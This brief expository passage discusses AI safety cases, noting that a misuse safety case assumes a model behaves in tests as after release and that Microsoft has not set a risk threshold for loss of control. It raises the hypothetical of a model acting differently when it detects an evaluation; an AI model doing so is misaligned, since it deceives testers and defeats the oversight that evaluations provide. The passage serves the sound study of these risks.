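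Even a safety case about misuse depends partly on how the model behaves. Clymer and colleagues have to assume that the model behaves in tests as it will after release, which would be false if it deliberately refused more often when it detected an evaluation. They think current systems are unlikely to do this, partly because models don't seem able to deceive testers reliably. A developer would need to re-examine the assumption for each more capable model, and filtering customers' requests could not provide evidence for it.

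For loss of control, Microsoft is still researching how to test a model before deployment and what level of risk to accept. Until it sets that level, it has no standard for judging whether any combination of safeguards is enough.
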